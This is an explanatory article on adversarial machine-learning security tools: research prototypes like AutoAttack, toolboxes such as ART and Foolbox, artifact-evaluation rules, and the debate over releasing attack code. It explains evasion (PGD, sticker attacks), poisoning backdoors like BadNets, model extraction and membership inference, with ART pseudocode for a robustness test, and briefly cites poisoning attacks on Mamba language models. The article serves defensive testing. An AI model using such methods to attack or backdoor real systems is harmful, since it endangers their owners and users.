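# Research-prototype security tools for machine learning: how they are released, which toolboxes exist and who can use them

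## What are security tools for machine learning, and when is one a prototype?

Security tools for machine learning are programs that attack a model to find its weak points, protect it, or measure how well it withstands attack. They come from adversarial machine learning, a research field that studies attacks exploiting the way models learn from data, rather than ordinary break-ins to the computers that run them. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes as AI 100-2, counted more than 11,000 papers in the field between 2021 and July 2024. Most of the field's code was first written for such a paper, and how much it has been developed since varies considerably.

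Suppose an engineer has trained a classifier to read road signs from camera images, and a customer wants evidence that it resists tampering. A search soon turns up AutoAttack, a public code repository. Croce and Hein proposed the method in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) because weak testing had made many defences seem robust when they were not. It combines four attacks with settings fixed in advance, so the user has nothing to tune. The repository's description is "Code relative to" followed by the paper's title. When the software index Ecosyste.ms last checked the repository, in September 2025, its latest change was from May 2024 and 22 issues were open.

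The engineer also finds the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which *Machine Learning in Python* (Raschka, Patterson and Nolet, 2020) lists among the Python libraries that offer both attacks and defences. A commercial option is AISpectra, which the Bosch brand AIShield sells as an online service or for installation on the customer's own machines. AIShield charges per assessed model or by enterprise licence. According to its documentation page *Image Classification*, the user supplies details such as the image dimensions, the number of classes and the framework behind the model. AIShield's sample report, *Vulnerability Analysis* (2024), gives an evasion attack an "efficacy" of 72%, sets the alert to "Critical" and recommends a defence, with AIShield's own among the remedies offered.

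Any of these would give the engineer a number to show the customer. Reading that number takes some vocabulary.

### Attacks

The definitions below follow Vassilev and colleagues and concern conventional models, meaning any model other than a large language model. (Language models are open to further attacks through their prompts.)

An *evasion attack* alters an input so that a trained model gives a wrong answer. The altered input is called an *adversarial example*. In 2018 Eykholt and colleagues put small stickers on stop signs. A classifier then misread the signs every time in the laboratory and, as Raschka and colleagues report, in 85% of video frames from a moving vehicle.

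With a digital image and full access to the model, an attacker can search for the alteration mechanically. Training adjusts a model's weights to lower its loss, the measure of its error. The attack leaves the weights alone and adjusts the pixels to raise the loss. In the widely used method called projected gradient descent (PGD), each step is

x ← Π(x + α · sign(∇L)),

where x is the current image, ∇L is the direction in pixel space that raises the loss fastest, and α is the step size. The projection Π pulls the image back whenever it has drifted further from the original than the rules of the test allow. Two of AutoAttack's four attacks are versions of PGD that spare the user the choice of α.

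A *poisoning attack* alters the training data or the model itself so that the trained model misbehaves. In BadNets (2017), Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some training images and changed the labels of those images to a class they had chosen. The model learned to assign any image with the patch to that class.

*Model extraction* means learning a model's parameters or architecture by sending it queries. Tramèr and colleagues did this to several online prediction services, whose models ranged from logistic regression to neural networks. An attacker generally can't make an exact copy, but a copy that performs about as well is often enough, because the attacker can study it and prepare stronger attacks on the original.

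Privacy attacks try to reveal information about a model's training data. The best-known kind, *membership inference*, tests whether a particular record was in the training set. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with one rare disease, learning that someone's record was in the training set reveals their diagnosis. Models tend to have a lower loss on records they were trained on, so in a simple version of the attack, the attacker computes the loss on a record and guesses "member" if it falls below a threshold.

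### Defences

*Adversarial training* is the most direct defence against evasion. The developer generates adversarial examples during training and trains the model on them with their correct labels. The road-sign model, for example, would learn from doctored stop signs labelled "stop". Adversarial training is one of the few defences that have remained effective against stronger attacks, but it requires much more computation and usually lowers accuracy somewhat on ordinary images.

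*Input filtering* cleans data before the model uses it. To protect spam filters from poisoning, Nelson and colleagues proposed leaving out any training message whose addition lowers the filter's accuracy. At prediction time, a program can smooth each image slightly to try to remove an attacker's small changes.

*Detection* means trying to recognise and reject adversarial examples, without necessarily working out the right answer. Its record is poor. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detection methods, and Vassilev and colleagues cite later work showing that detection is as hard as building a defence.

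*Differentially private training* protects the training records. The usual algorithm, DP-SGD, limits how much any single record can influence the model during training and adds random noise. This puts a mathematical bound on how well any membership inference attack can do, a much stronger guarantee than the other defences here provide. It does nothing against model extraction, and the noise tends to reduce accuracy.

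### Threat models and robust accuracy

A *threat model* describes what an attacker wants, knows and can change. The attacker's knowledge most affects the choice of tool. In a *white-box attack*, the attacker has access to the model's internals, while in a *black-box attack* they can only send inputs and see outputs. Black-box attacks are closer to what an outsider can do to a deployed system, and recent ones typically need fewer than 1,000 queries per success. Testers still use white-box attacks because a model that withstands a fully informed attacker should also withstand a less informed one.

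What the attacker can change needs a number. The *perturbation budget*, written ε, is the largest change to an input that an evasion test allows:

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε,

with x the original image and x′ the altered one. The bars stand for some measure of distance, and the choice matters. Under the maximum norm (ℓ∞), ε limits the change to each single pixel. If brightness runs from 0 to 255, a budget of 8 lets the attacker shift every pixel by up to 8 steps, which people hardly notice. The ℓ2 norm limits the overall size of the change, and ℓ0 counts how many pixels differ. (The privacy literature also uses ε, for the strength of a differential privacy guarantee. The two have nothing to do with each other.)

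*Robust accuracy* is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack. If a model classifies 90 of 100 images correctly without an attack, and an attack within the budget makes it misclassify 40 of those 90, 50 remain correct and robust accuracy is 50%. The attack's success rate, measured over the 90 images the model originally classified correctly, is 40/90, or about 44%.

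The 50% is an upper limit, because an attack searches only some of the alterations that the budget permits and a better attack may break more images. Croce and Hein therefore combine four different attacks and count an image as robust only if all four fail to break it. A weak or badly configured attack can produce a misleadingly high score, which is worse than no score.

The sample report's 72% is harder to interpret. If it is a share of the images the model had classified correctly, then in the example above the model still classifies about 25 of the 100 images correctly after the attack. If it is a share of all the images, that number is 18. Either figure also needs to be reported with its ε, since a large enough budget breaks any classifier.

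A sticker on a road sign changes a few pixels by a large amount, which puts it outside an ℓ∞ budget of 8, so a good score under that budget is little evidence of how the road-sign engineer's model handles stickers. Real attackers may not use optimisation at all. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study in which Apruzzese and colleagues examined 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing pages had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made by cropping, masking and blurring.

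### Forms of release

Catalogues of these tools tend to record what each tool does and whether it is available. *Attacks, Defenses, and Tools* (Fazelnia, Khokhlov and Mirakhorli, 2022), for instance, describes each tool's inputs and outputs, whether it attacks or defends, and its availability, such as open-source or commercial. An engineer also needs to know whether the code will run on an unfamiliar model and who will fix it if it doesn't.

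*Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2021) is a better guide, and distinguishes three grades of code. Research-caliber code is written to get through experiments quickly. Lavin and colleagues write that "hacky code is okay" at this stage and discourage full test coverage, though they want the code organised and versioned. Prototype-caliber code has designed interfaces, reasonable documentation, and unit and integration tests, but its programmers still expect it to be rewritten or scrapped. Product-caliber code meets precise specifications, with comprehensive tests and well-defined interfaces, because people outside the team will depend on it.

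They have in mind a company that carries one technology from research to deployment. Security tools mostly reach their users in four forms, and the grades fit these only loosely:

| | Paper's repository | Toolbox | Hardened internal tool | Supported product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | Whatever the experiments needed | Unit and integration tests | Thorough, on the firm's own models | Thorough, by the vendor |
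| Documentation | A readme file and the paper | Guides and examples for strangers | Notes for colleagues | Full user documentation |
| Interface | Shaped by one set of experiments | Common to many methods | Shaped by the firm's own systems | Specified, with notice of changes |
| Maintenance | While the authors have time | A group of maintainers | The team that relies on it | The vendor |
| Support | A public list of issues | A public list of issues and other users | Colleagues | A contract |

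These are only tendencies, and some repositories have better tests than some products. Anyone can read a repository, but a buyer usually cannot inspect a product's tests. Some repositories have also been through artifact evaluation, in which conference volunteers check released research code and award badges.

The engineer will quite possibly end up making the hardened internal tool, which outsiders seldom see. The engineer would keep to one version of AutoAttack, write a *wrapper* (code that gives the road-sign model the interface AutoAttack expects), add tests, and run the result on every new version of the classifier. Lavin and colleagues treat such internal use, mainly by a firm's own data scientists, as a separate kind of deployment, with different constraints from those on a system that faces real users.

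The literature on research software uses "prototype" as a description, not a criticism. RSQKit's *Three-Tier Model of Research Software*, a guide that builds on work by the Australian Research Data Commons, places "prototype tools" between analysis scripts and shared infrastructure, and defines them as software that demonstrates a new idea for use beyond its original project. Its example is GROMACS, a widely used molecular dynamics package. Hasselbring, Katz and van Nieuwpoort (2026) go further in *Technology Research Software*, arguing that in fields which invent technology the software is itself a result of the research, as when a computer scientist builds a prototype compiler to compare language designs.

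That seems right, and it explains why nobody should expect a paper's repository to look like a product. But someone who has to rely on the code needs a narrower definition. For them, a prototype is software that shows a method works in its authors' setting but lacks the tests, support and stable interface of a product. AutoAttack's repository would mostly fit this definition, while GROMACS would not.

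### Technology readiness levels

Engineers have an older scale for this kind of judgement, NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)*, which runs from 1, where someone has reported the basic principles, to 9, where the system has worked in an actual mission. Software at level 3 has limited functionality, used to check the critical properties. At level 6, a prototype handles realistic problems at full scale. At level 7, most of the bugs are gone but documentation is still "limited". Documentation is complete only at level 8, and sustained engineering support appears at level 9. A program can therefore work well in realistic conditions while still offering newcomers little documentation and no sustained support.

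Hasselbring and colleagues apply the same nine levels to research software. Level 3 is a prototype that validates initial concepts, and level 6 is a beta release. They add that one package can be at different levels in different projects at the same time. AutoAttack, for example, does what Croce and Hein wrote it to do for researchers who want to compare defences on public benchmarks, but it is arguably nearer level 3 for an engineer who is worried that stickers could fool a road-sign model.

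The scale fits machine learning imperfectly. NASA devised it for hardware and software that behave the same way each time, but a model that passed in the laboratory may perform worse once the data change. In *RAIL*, Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez (2026) therefore merge three AI-specific versions into one nine-level scale. A method that has beaten baselines on public benchmarks gets level 3. Level 5 requires real data from the intended use, and level 9 requires monitoring after deployment. They also rate a system at the level of its least mature essential part, so a polished commercial service built around a newly prototyped attack would rank no higher than the attack.

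Even this scale is hard to apply to defences, because it mainly measures where a technology has worked so far, and an attacker can look for cases where it fails. Tramèr and colleagues circumvented 13 published defences with *adaptive attacks*, each designed against a particular defence by someone who knew how it worked. Good software tests and documentation would not have stopped these attacks. A toolbox can contain a well-maintained implementation of a defence that was broken years ago, and the attack that breaks it may be in a rough repository that has not been updated since 2024.

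## Why is attack and defence code released as research code?

Most of this code stays rough because researchers build their careers on papers, and the code for a paper only has to work once. Projects also end, experiments are narrow, and many defences fail before anyone could turn them into a product. There are good counts of what repositories lack, but these explanations come mostly from researchers arguing about their own field.

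### Papers come first

In *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, Keita and Homan (2026) blame a "publish-or-perish" culture that rewards novelty and strong numbers, but they do not measure its effect. They also point out that at most conferences, volunteers examine the code only after the paper has been accepted, so its quality cannot affect the decision.

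Wolter and Veeramacheneni (2025) argue in *More Rigorous Software Engineering Would Improve Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* that competition also encourages groups to skip tests, packaging and a record of dependencies so that they can finish and publish sooner. They think this loses time over several years, because groups build on their own old code and a bug in evaluation code can invalidate a whole project. But the group saves time immediately, and the bug causes trouble only later, possibly for a different student.

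Machine learning code is also harder to test than ordinary software. A neural network often has no clearly defined correct output to compare against, its results can vary between runs, and training takes too long to repeat after every change. Wolter and Veeramacheneni therefore suggest concentrating tests on the code that prepares the data, where they expect more of the bugs to be.

Researchers generally want to share their code. *Understanding and Improving Artifact Sharing in Software Engineering Research* (2020) is a survey about *research artifacts*, the code, data and scripts released with a paper so that others can check or reuse the work. Many respondents thought the community should encourage and reward sharing, and some saw it as a service to their colleagues. Researchers with this attitude will put their code online, but they still don't have the weeks needed to make it usable by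 strangers.

### What the repositories contain

Wolter and Veeramacheneni also measured the result by collecting the GitHub links in papers from ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, for 2014 to 2024. They searched the top folder of each repository for files that indicate good engineering practice, and did the same for the 2024 papers of two similar conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS. Their 2024 sample contained 1,008 repositories from ICML, 898 from ICLR and 1,568 from NeurIPS.

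| What they looked for | Share of ICML 2024 repositories | What a user can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Readme file | 95% | Find out what the code is and how to start it |
| Licence | About 50% | Use the code legally |
| Separate file listing dependencies | 39.2% | Install the libraries the code needs |
| Packaging files | About 25% | Install the code itself as a library |

Signs of automated testing were rare too, and Wolter and Veeramacheneni conclude that the community works largely without it.

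The missing licences may be the most serious gap for a company. If a repository has no licence, GitHub's terms of service let the public view and copy it on the site, but allow no other use. The road-sign engineer could learn from such code, but would have no permission to build it into the firm's own tests.

These figures are estimates. The study covers all of machine learning, and security code could be better or worse. Wolter and Veeramacheneni examined the repositories as they stood in 2025, and authors may have added or removed files after publishing their papers. Some projects list their dependencies in a packaging file, so 39.2% understates the share that document them. The crawl also collected any GitHub link in a paper, so some of the repositories presumably belong to other people, and a library that many papers cite is likely to be in better shape than most. These errors are much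 too small to change the conclusion that typical research code falls short of a product.

NeurIPS asks authors in its guidelines to provide a licence and a dependency file. Yet in 2024 it had the lowest share of licensed repositories of the three conferences, and no more dependency files than the others. Such requests seem to have little effect when ignoring them has no consequences.

### Short projects and narrow experiments

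Doctoral students graduate and grants run out, which plausibly often leaves nobody responsible for maintaining the code, but there is little evidence for this. Wolter and Veeramacheneni observe that team members "come and go" and that newcomers then have to guess which library versions their predecessors used. They use this to argue for documentation, and did not follow any repository after its main author left.

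Researchers write code for a narrow purpose. *A Systematic Mapping Study on Testing of Machine Learning Programs* (Sherin, Khan and Iqbal, 2019) reviewed 37 papers published up to January 2019, only ten of which tested their technique on more than one model or program. The most common dataset, used in 11 papers, was MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. Only five papers dealt with security or safety, so the review describes machine learning testing in general, but attack code has a similar purpose. To compare a new attack with three older ones on one dataset, a researcher needs a script that loads that dataset, runs the four attacks and prints a table. The script does not need to accept a road-sign model with different image sizes.

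Code written for a narrow research use can become dangerous when someone reuses it in a different setting. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Rani and Rossow, 2026) describes a published tool that identifies software versions on a remote machine. The tool inserts the machine's address, exactly as the user typed it, into an operating system command. This is harmless when the researcher types the address, but if a company puts the same code behind a public web form, a visitor can type a command where the address should go, and the company's server will run it.

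As a remedy, *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) recommends releasing the artifact that reproduces a paper's figures separately from any general-purpose library, so that the artifact can stay frozen while the library develops. This is good advice, though releasing the library is extra work that the paper doesn't need.

### Defences that do not last

There is little reason to maintain the code for a defence that fails soon after publication. Such failures are common. Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 published defences, and Carlini and Wagner broke ten detection methods. These failures probably discourage investment, and weak demand from industry would have the same effect.

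This is only part of the explanation, because it applies to defences and not to attacks. AutoAttack became a standard way to measure robustness, but its public code is still a research paper's repository with a list of open issues. A broken defence is also still of some use as research code, because anyone who designs a new attack needs old defences to test it on.

### From missing code to artifact evaluation

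In 2019 an engineer would often have found no code to download. Sherin and colleagues reviewed 37 papers, of which nine presented a tool, and only three of the tools could be downloaded: DeepFool, DeepXplore and DeepConcolic. DeepFool misleads a neural network by making small changes to images. DeepXplore looks for inputs that activate neurons left inactive by earlier tests, and DeepConcolic generates test inputs by combining ordinary runs of a network with symbolic analysis.

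The main institutional response has been artifact evaluation. It began as a voluntary process at the software-engineering conference ESEC/FSE in 2011 and has since spread to the leading security conferences. The three usual badges certify quite different things. The definitions below follow secartifacts, a website that publishes artifact rules for USENIX Security, one of the four leading security conferences.

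| Badge | What the evaluators confirm | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Artifacts Available | A permanent public copy exists | Whether the code works, is correct or has documentation |
| Artifacts Functional | The main components, instructions and scripts are there, and the software runs | Whether its output supports the paper's claims |
| Results Reproduced | The evaluators obtained results that support the main claims, within a tolerance | Whether the method works on other models and data |

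The checks have to fit into the time that volunteers can give. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy's *Artifact Evaluation Process* for 2026 limits each experiment to about one day. Researchers with longer experiments can submit a scaled-down version if they explain why it still supports the paper. To earn the Functional badge, code must also run on machines other than the authors', so it can't contain hard-coded file paths or addresses, which are one of the most common annoyances of research code.

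Keita and Homan object that a working artifact doesn't show where a paper's numbers came from. Evaluators who award the Functional badge check only that the code can produce results, so an author could submit genuine, working code and report figures from a different, more favourable run. Keita and Homan want conferences to require a signed record that ties the published numbers to a particular run. A service that the author doesn't control would make this record during the experiment. They have built such a system, K-Veritas.

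The objection has less force against the Results Reproduced badge, because the evaluators obtain supporting results themselves. Even then, a rerun that matches within a tolerance, perhaps at a reduced scale, cannot prove that the original table is genuine. The table's origin matters less to an engineer who wants to use the code, because an attack that works well on the engineer's own model is useful regardless of how the paper's results were produced.

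The engineer needs code that can be adapted, which none of the badges in the table guarantees. In the Information Sciences Institute report *Even verified cybersecurity research artifacts can be hard to reuse*, the computer scientist Jelena Mirkovic explains that reproducing means running the same code on the same data, and that changing the code or applying it to other data can be much harder. Mirkovic and Balenson (2026), in *Living artifacts enabling vertical progress in cybersecurity research*, argue that artifact evaluation has improved availability and quality but has not yet increased reuse. They propose "living artifacts", which run readily on public research computers and which other teams can extend in numbered versions.

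Evaluators also don't check whether the code is safe to run. Rani and Rossow used automatic tools to scan 1,388 artifacts from the four leading security conferences of 2023 to 2025, which produced 132,431 warnings. They then examined 250 by hand, five from each of the 50 most widespread types. Of these, 138 were false alarms. Another 102 concerned risky coding habits, but the researchers could not establish that untrusted input could trigger them as the code is currently used. For the remaining ten (4%), they found a plausible way for an attacker to exploit the code if someone reused it. That percentage is not an estimate for all the warnings, because the sample leaves out rarer types.

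One of the most common warnings concerns pickle, a format Python programs often use to save data. Opening a pickle file can run whatever code its creator put inside. This matters for anyone who downloads models, because PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, has a loading function that uses pickle. Rani and Rossow found a verification tool that saves its parsed input in a pickle file. On the next run, the tool opens that file before checking that it is the right one. Research groups routinely exchange the tool's input files, so a stranger could supply an ordinary-looking input along with a malicious pickle file, whose code the tool would run.

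### USENIX Security's release rule

Until recently, authors could decline to take part. USENIX Security changed this in 2025, when it introduced a policy of sharing artifacts by default, according to its *Artifact Evaluation* page. For 2026, USENIX, the association that runs the conference, accepts a paper only if a check confirms that the promised artifacts are available. Authors who can't share something must explain why when they submit the paper. If the reviewers disagree, the authors must release the material or the conference won't publish the paper. Licensing restrictions, confidentiality agreements and ethical concerns can all be good reasons not to share. As an example of an ethical concern, USENIX gives zero-day exploits, which are attacks on flaws that the software's maker has not yet fixed.

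Authors must now place a copy of their code in a permanent archive such as Zenodo, because the owner of a GitHub page can change or delete it. An engineer can therefore expect to find the code years later as it was when archived, though nobody has promised to update it. Authors must answer the evaluators' questions for a few weeks, but they don't have to help users afterwards. The Functional and Results Reproduced badges remain optional.

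The counts in ReproDB, a database of artifact evaluations, reflect this. Its table *Security Conferences* lists these totals for USENIX Security:

| | 2024 | 2025, first year of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Artifacts evaluated | 142 | 394 |
| Functional badge | 126 (89%) | 204 (52%) |
| Results Reproduced badge | 99 (70%) | 150 (38%) |

More artifacts passed the harder checks than before, but most of the increase is code that the committee did not certify as working. Some of it may work well, since authors can choose not to apply for certification. Other conferences have been less strict; the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy "strongly encouraged" its 2026 authors to share.

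ReproDB's *Systems vs. Security* calls such mandates the most effective way to raise participation. Vansteenhuyse, Bols and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *Not All Those Who Share Are Lost*. They built a program to find artifact links in close to 9,000 papers from the four leading security conferences since 2000. Sharing rose steadily over the 25 years, with large differences between subfields. Recent policy changes did not consistently coincide with further increases, but did coincide with a clear move to stable archives.

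The two findings are compatible because ReproDB counts artifacts that went through evaluation, while Vansteenhuyse and colleagues count links in papers. Under a mandate, researchers can submit a great deal of code for evaluation that they would have posted on GitHub anyway. If most of the evaluated code was of this kind, the rule has made research code easier to find and cite, but has done less to get more code released.

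### The dispute over publishing attack code

It is hard to set release rules for code written to defeat a security system. *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (2026) makes the usual argument for publishing such code, which is that secrecy would leave practitioners unaware of threats that determined adversaries could discover for themselves. Publication also helps defenders in adversarial machine learning, who need strong attack code to measure robust accuracy and carry out adversarial training.

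Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, question how widely such reasoning applies. They wrote after OpenAI had delayed releasing the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. Critics of the delay argued that bad actors would build such models anyway, that defenders needed to study them and that secrecy does not work. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that these arguments come from debates about software vulnerabilities, where they often hold because programmers can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to everyone.

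Where those conditions aren't met, publication may do more harm than good. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. The only complete remedy was for each building to replace its lock system. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible, though publishing was normal in his own field, computer security.

Shevlane and Dafoe's framework compares what attackers and defenders each gain from publication. Publication helps attackers only if they would not have obtained the knowledge anyway and can use it. The same two conditions apply to defenders, whose gain also depends on how many people will work on a solution, whether a good one exists and how easily it can be spread. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in "a significant fraction of cases", and more often than in computer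 security.

The framework's main examples are AI systems that imitate people, such as a cloned voice that criminals used to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. Defending against that means changing how people recognise one another. For attacks on classifiers, the case for publishing is mixed under this framework. Publication is easier to justify when a firm runs its model centrally and can update it in one place, and because developers can use the attacks directly in training and testing. It is harder to justify because evasion exploits something basic about how models learn, which no patch removes completely, and because a model inside millions of cars is harder to replace than one on a server.

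Publishing code most helps attackers of middling ability, because very capable ones can rebuild it from the paper and incapable ones can't use it at all. Shevlane and Dafoe call this middle range the "Goldilocks zone". They expect code, as opposed to the ideas in a paper, to be especially useful to less capable actors. That applies to defenders too. The road-sign engineer can run an attack that someone else has written, but might struggle to write one from the equations. Withholding code to stop unskilled attackers therefore also keeps it from many of the people who most need to test their models.

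Researchers often defend releasing a particular attack by saying that similar ones are already public or soon will be. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this as a basis for the decision, because every researcher could say the same. They argue that each researcher should instead ask what the whole field ought to do.

### What researchers release

Code release practices vary considerably, even between similar attacks. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, a 2026 survey of attacks and defences that use image- and text-generating diffusion models, found that some papers release code openly, some delay its release and some include a statement on responsible disclosure. The survey doesn't endorse any of these practices, but calls for a more uniform norm.

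Researchers behind two attacks on malware detectors made very different choices about releasing their code. *DroidBreaker* (2026) alters malicious Android apps so that machine-learning detectors miss them. Its developers published the code to allow fair comparisons and better defences, with usage guidelines and a licence that forbids harmful applications. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attack on a classifier that Gmail uses. The researchers obtained permission before testing it on the live system and then helped the Gmail team fix the weakness. They published their defence code but kept the attack code private so that criminals could not use it in malware campaigns, though universities may ask for access.

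Releasing the working attack code would have saved a criminal the effort of adapting the public methods the researchers used to malware. This was a reason to withhold the code even though the Gmail team's fix stopped the attacks described in the paper, which would normally be an argument for release. A company that wanted to test its own detector would also have to adapt the methods itself, since the offer of access mentions only universities.

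Other researchers rely on licences and stated intentions. *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025), a paper on image classifiers, comes with code for research purposes under licences meant to encourage responsible use. The code for *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks* has an MIT licence and a statement that its intended use is defensive research. An MIT licence permits practically any use, so the statement is more a request than a restriction. Even a strict licence is unlikely to deter someone already distributing malware, though it is more likely to deter a company that has lawyers check the terms.

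As a compromise, USENIX lets authors put sensitive artifacts in a permanent archive with access on request, as long as they publish everything else. This preserves the code and lets them decide who gets it, but they have to review requests from people they don't know for as long as the archive lasts.

Both sides of the dispute base their arguments mainly on what attackers could do. Shevlane and Dafoe offer a theoretical framework but don't count cases in which published code led to an attack, and *DroidBreaker* acknowledges the possibility of misuse without estimating it. Apruzzese and colleagues examined phishing pages whose makers had used simple image edits that required no research code. This is some evidence about real behaviour, but one set of phishing pages is little evidence about malware authors. Rani and Rossow counted 23,280 copies of the GitHub repositories in their collection,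 but download figures like this don't distinguish copies made by criminals from those made by students.

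## Which open toolboxes exist for conventional models, and how do they work?

A *toolbox* is a reusable library that puts many attacks, defences or measurements behind one interface. Without one, a researcher who wants to compare a new attack with ten older ones might have to adapt ten repositories, each with its own data format and library versions. Most of the toolboxes below come from research groups and deal mainly with evasion of image classifiers. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) is the broadest, and IBM wrote it for software developers as well as researchers.

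### From CleverHans to ART

A group that included people at Google Brain and Pennsylvania State University released CleverHans in 2016. *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2016) explains that when researchers write their own version of an attack and report high accuracy under it, readers can't tell whether the model is robust or the attack is badly written. CleverHans therefore supplies *reference implementations*, standard versions of each attack that everyone can run. Developers can also use them for adversarial training. Version 2.1.0 has eleven attacks and runs on TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning framework. Users supply and prepare their own test data.

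High accuracy on a CleverHans benchmark does not guarantee that a model is robust, although Papernot and colleagues say it assures researchers of this. Their sample report gives a test accuracy of 97.9% under the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step of length ε in the direction that PGD would follow. A model can resist that one step and still fail against many small ones. Shared code makes two results comparable, but if the attack is too weak, neither result is good evidence of robustness.

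AdversariaLib came out of a different tradition, the study of spam and malware filters. Corona, Biggio and Maiorca (2016) call it the first open-source library for evaluating the security of machine learning, though the first CleverHans report had come out a month earlier. It had only one attack but could simulate an attacker without access to the model. The user collects similar data, labels it by querying the target, trains a *surrogate* model on it and attacks the surrogate instead. Examples that fool the surrogate often fool the target too. In one demonstration on handwritten digits, the attack altered a 3 until the classifier labeled it a 7, although it looked nothing like one.

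Rauber, Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Foolbox*, set out to improve on CleverHans. Their toolbox worked with six frameworks and had more than 15 attacks. It also changed what the user measures. In the CleverHans sample report, the user fixes ε and counts the images that the model still gets right. Foolbox instead searches, for each image x, for the smallest change δ that fools the model:

ρ(x) = min d(x, x + δ), over all δ for which x + δ is adversarial,

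where d is a measure of distance. The average of ρ(x) over many images is the model's robustness. Nobody can find the true minimum for a realistic network, so Rauber and colleagues advise running as many attacks as possible and keeping the smallest change that any of them finds. Like robust accuracy, the result can only flatter the model.

Robust accuracy at a budget ε is the share of images for which ρ(x) is larger than ε, counting ρ as zero for images the model already gets wrong. Measuring the minimum change for each image therefore gives robust accuracy at every budget. The average minimum change is less informative, because models with the same average can differ in robust accuracy. Suppose that fooling one model takes a change of 4 on every image, while fooling another takes 1 on half the images and 7 on the rest. Both average 4, but at a budget of 3 the first model has a robust accuracy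 of 100% and the second has 50%.

Foolbox also tunes many attack settings automatically. For the fast gradient sign method, it searches for the smallest step size that works, so the user doesn't have to choose one. For more complicated attacks, it tunes only some settings to save time.

CleverHans and Foolbox both come with a request that users report the version number with their results, because a bug fix can change a score. CleverHans results are comparable if the first part of the version number is the same, but Foolbox results are comparable only if the first two parts match.

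IBM Research Ireland released ART on 17 April 2018. Nicolae and Sinn (2018) wrote in *The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* that it was meant for researchers comparing new defences with existing ones, and for developers protecting real systems, who could combine several defences. They said its emphasis on defence was the main difference from similar projects. Muppidi (2018), then chief technology officer of IBM Security, wrote that most earlier libraries offered only attacks. This was broadly right, though CleverHans already included adversarial training as a defence.

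The first release of ART covered only neural networks written in TensorFlow or Keras, and was mainly for image recognition. Version 0.3.0 added a defence against poisoning, as IBM Research's *The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v0.3.0* describes. Version 1.0 extended ART to other kinds of model, such as decision trees, and to tabular data, the kind many companies have. Version 1.4, released in 2020, also covered model extraction and attacks on privacy, according to IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox*. IBM had given the project to the Linux Foundation that summer.

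### How a test in ART works

Suppose that the road-sign engineer has a PyTorch model that sorts images of 64 × 64 pixels into 43 kinds of sign. A PGD test in ART looks roughly like this:

```
estimator = PyTorchClassifier(
    model, loss = cross_entropy,
    input_shape = (3, 64, 64), nb_classes = 43,
    clip_values = (0, 1), preprocessing = (mean, std))

attack = ProjectedGradientDescent(
    estimator, norm = infinity,
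    eps = 8/255, eps_step = 2/255, max_iter = 100)

x_adv = attack.generate(x_test)

right_before = (class of estimator.predict(x_test)) == y_test
right_after  = (class of estimator.predict(x_adv))  == y_test
robust_accuracy = average(right_before AND right_after)
```

The first command wraps the model to create what ART calls an *estimator*. Every attack uses the estimator instead of calling PyTorch or TensorFlow directly. The engineer has to specify the loss function, the shape of the images, the number of classes, the permitted range of pixel values and any preprocessing. Users of AIShield's commercial service supply some of the same details.

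According to the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.estimators* page, an estimator that can compute the gradient of the loss works with white-box attacks. For a PyTorch network, the wrapper gets the gradient from PyTorch. An engineer who can reach the model only through an online service wraps a function that sends an image and returns the model's answer, and normally has to use black-box attacks. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018) also describes a wrapper that estimates the gradient from repeated queries, so that gradient-based attacks can run against such a service.

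The second command creates the attack and stores its settings. The third, `generate`, makes ART run 100 rounds of PGD on the images, getting each gradient from the estimator and keeping every pixel within the permitted range. It returns the altered images, which the last three lines score.

It helps to check the model's accuracy on unaltered images first, as the ART notebook *huggingface notebook.ipynb* does with 100 samples. If the wrapped model scores far below its known accuracy, the engineer probably declared something incorrectly when wrapping it.

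The scoring lines count an image only if the model classified it correctly both before and after the attack. This check is needed because `generate` received no correct labels, so ART by default uses the model's own prediction as the label and pushes the image away from it. If the model had misclassified a stop sign as a yield sign, the attack pushes the image away from "yield", and it may land on "stop". In the earlier example, the model gets 90 of 100 images right and the attack breaks 40 of them. If the attack also happens to correct four of the ten original mistakes, a script that scores only the altered images would report 54% accuracy instead of 50%.

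Passing in the correct labels would avoid this, but Nicolae and colleagues advise against it because of "label leaking", in which a model can learn during adversarial training to predict the correct label from the alteration itself and then appears more robust than it is.

All the attacks share one interface, so the engineer can switch to another by changing the second command. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's documentation index lists AutoAttack, so the engineer may not need to adapt Croce and Hein's repository. It also lists Adversarial Patch, which suits the worry about stickers much better than PGD does. This attack generates a patch that should still work when rotated or resized. The default settings on the toolbox's *art.attacks.evasion* page allow rotations of up to 22.5 degrees. The engineer needs one extra line of code to paste the patch onto the test images.

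### What the interface hides, and what it leaves to the user

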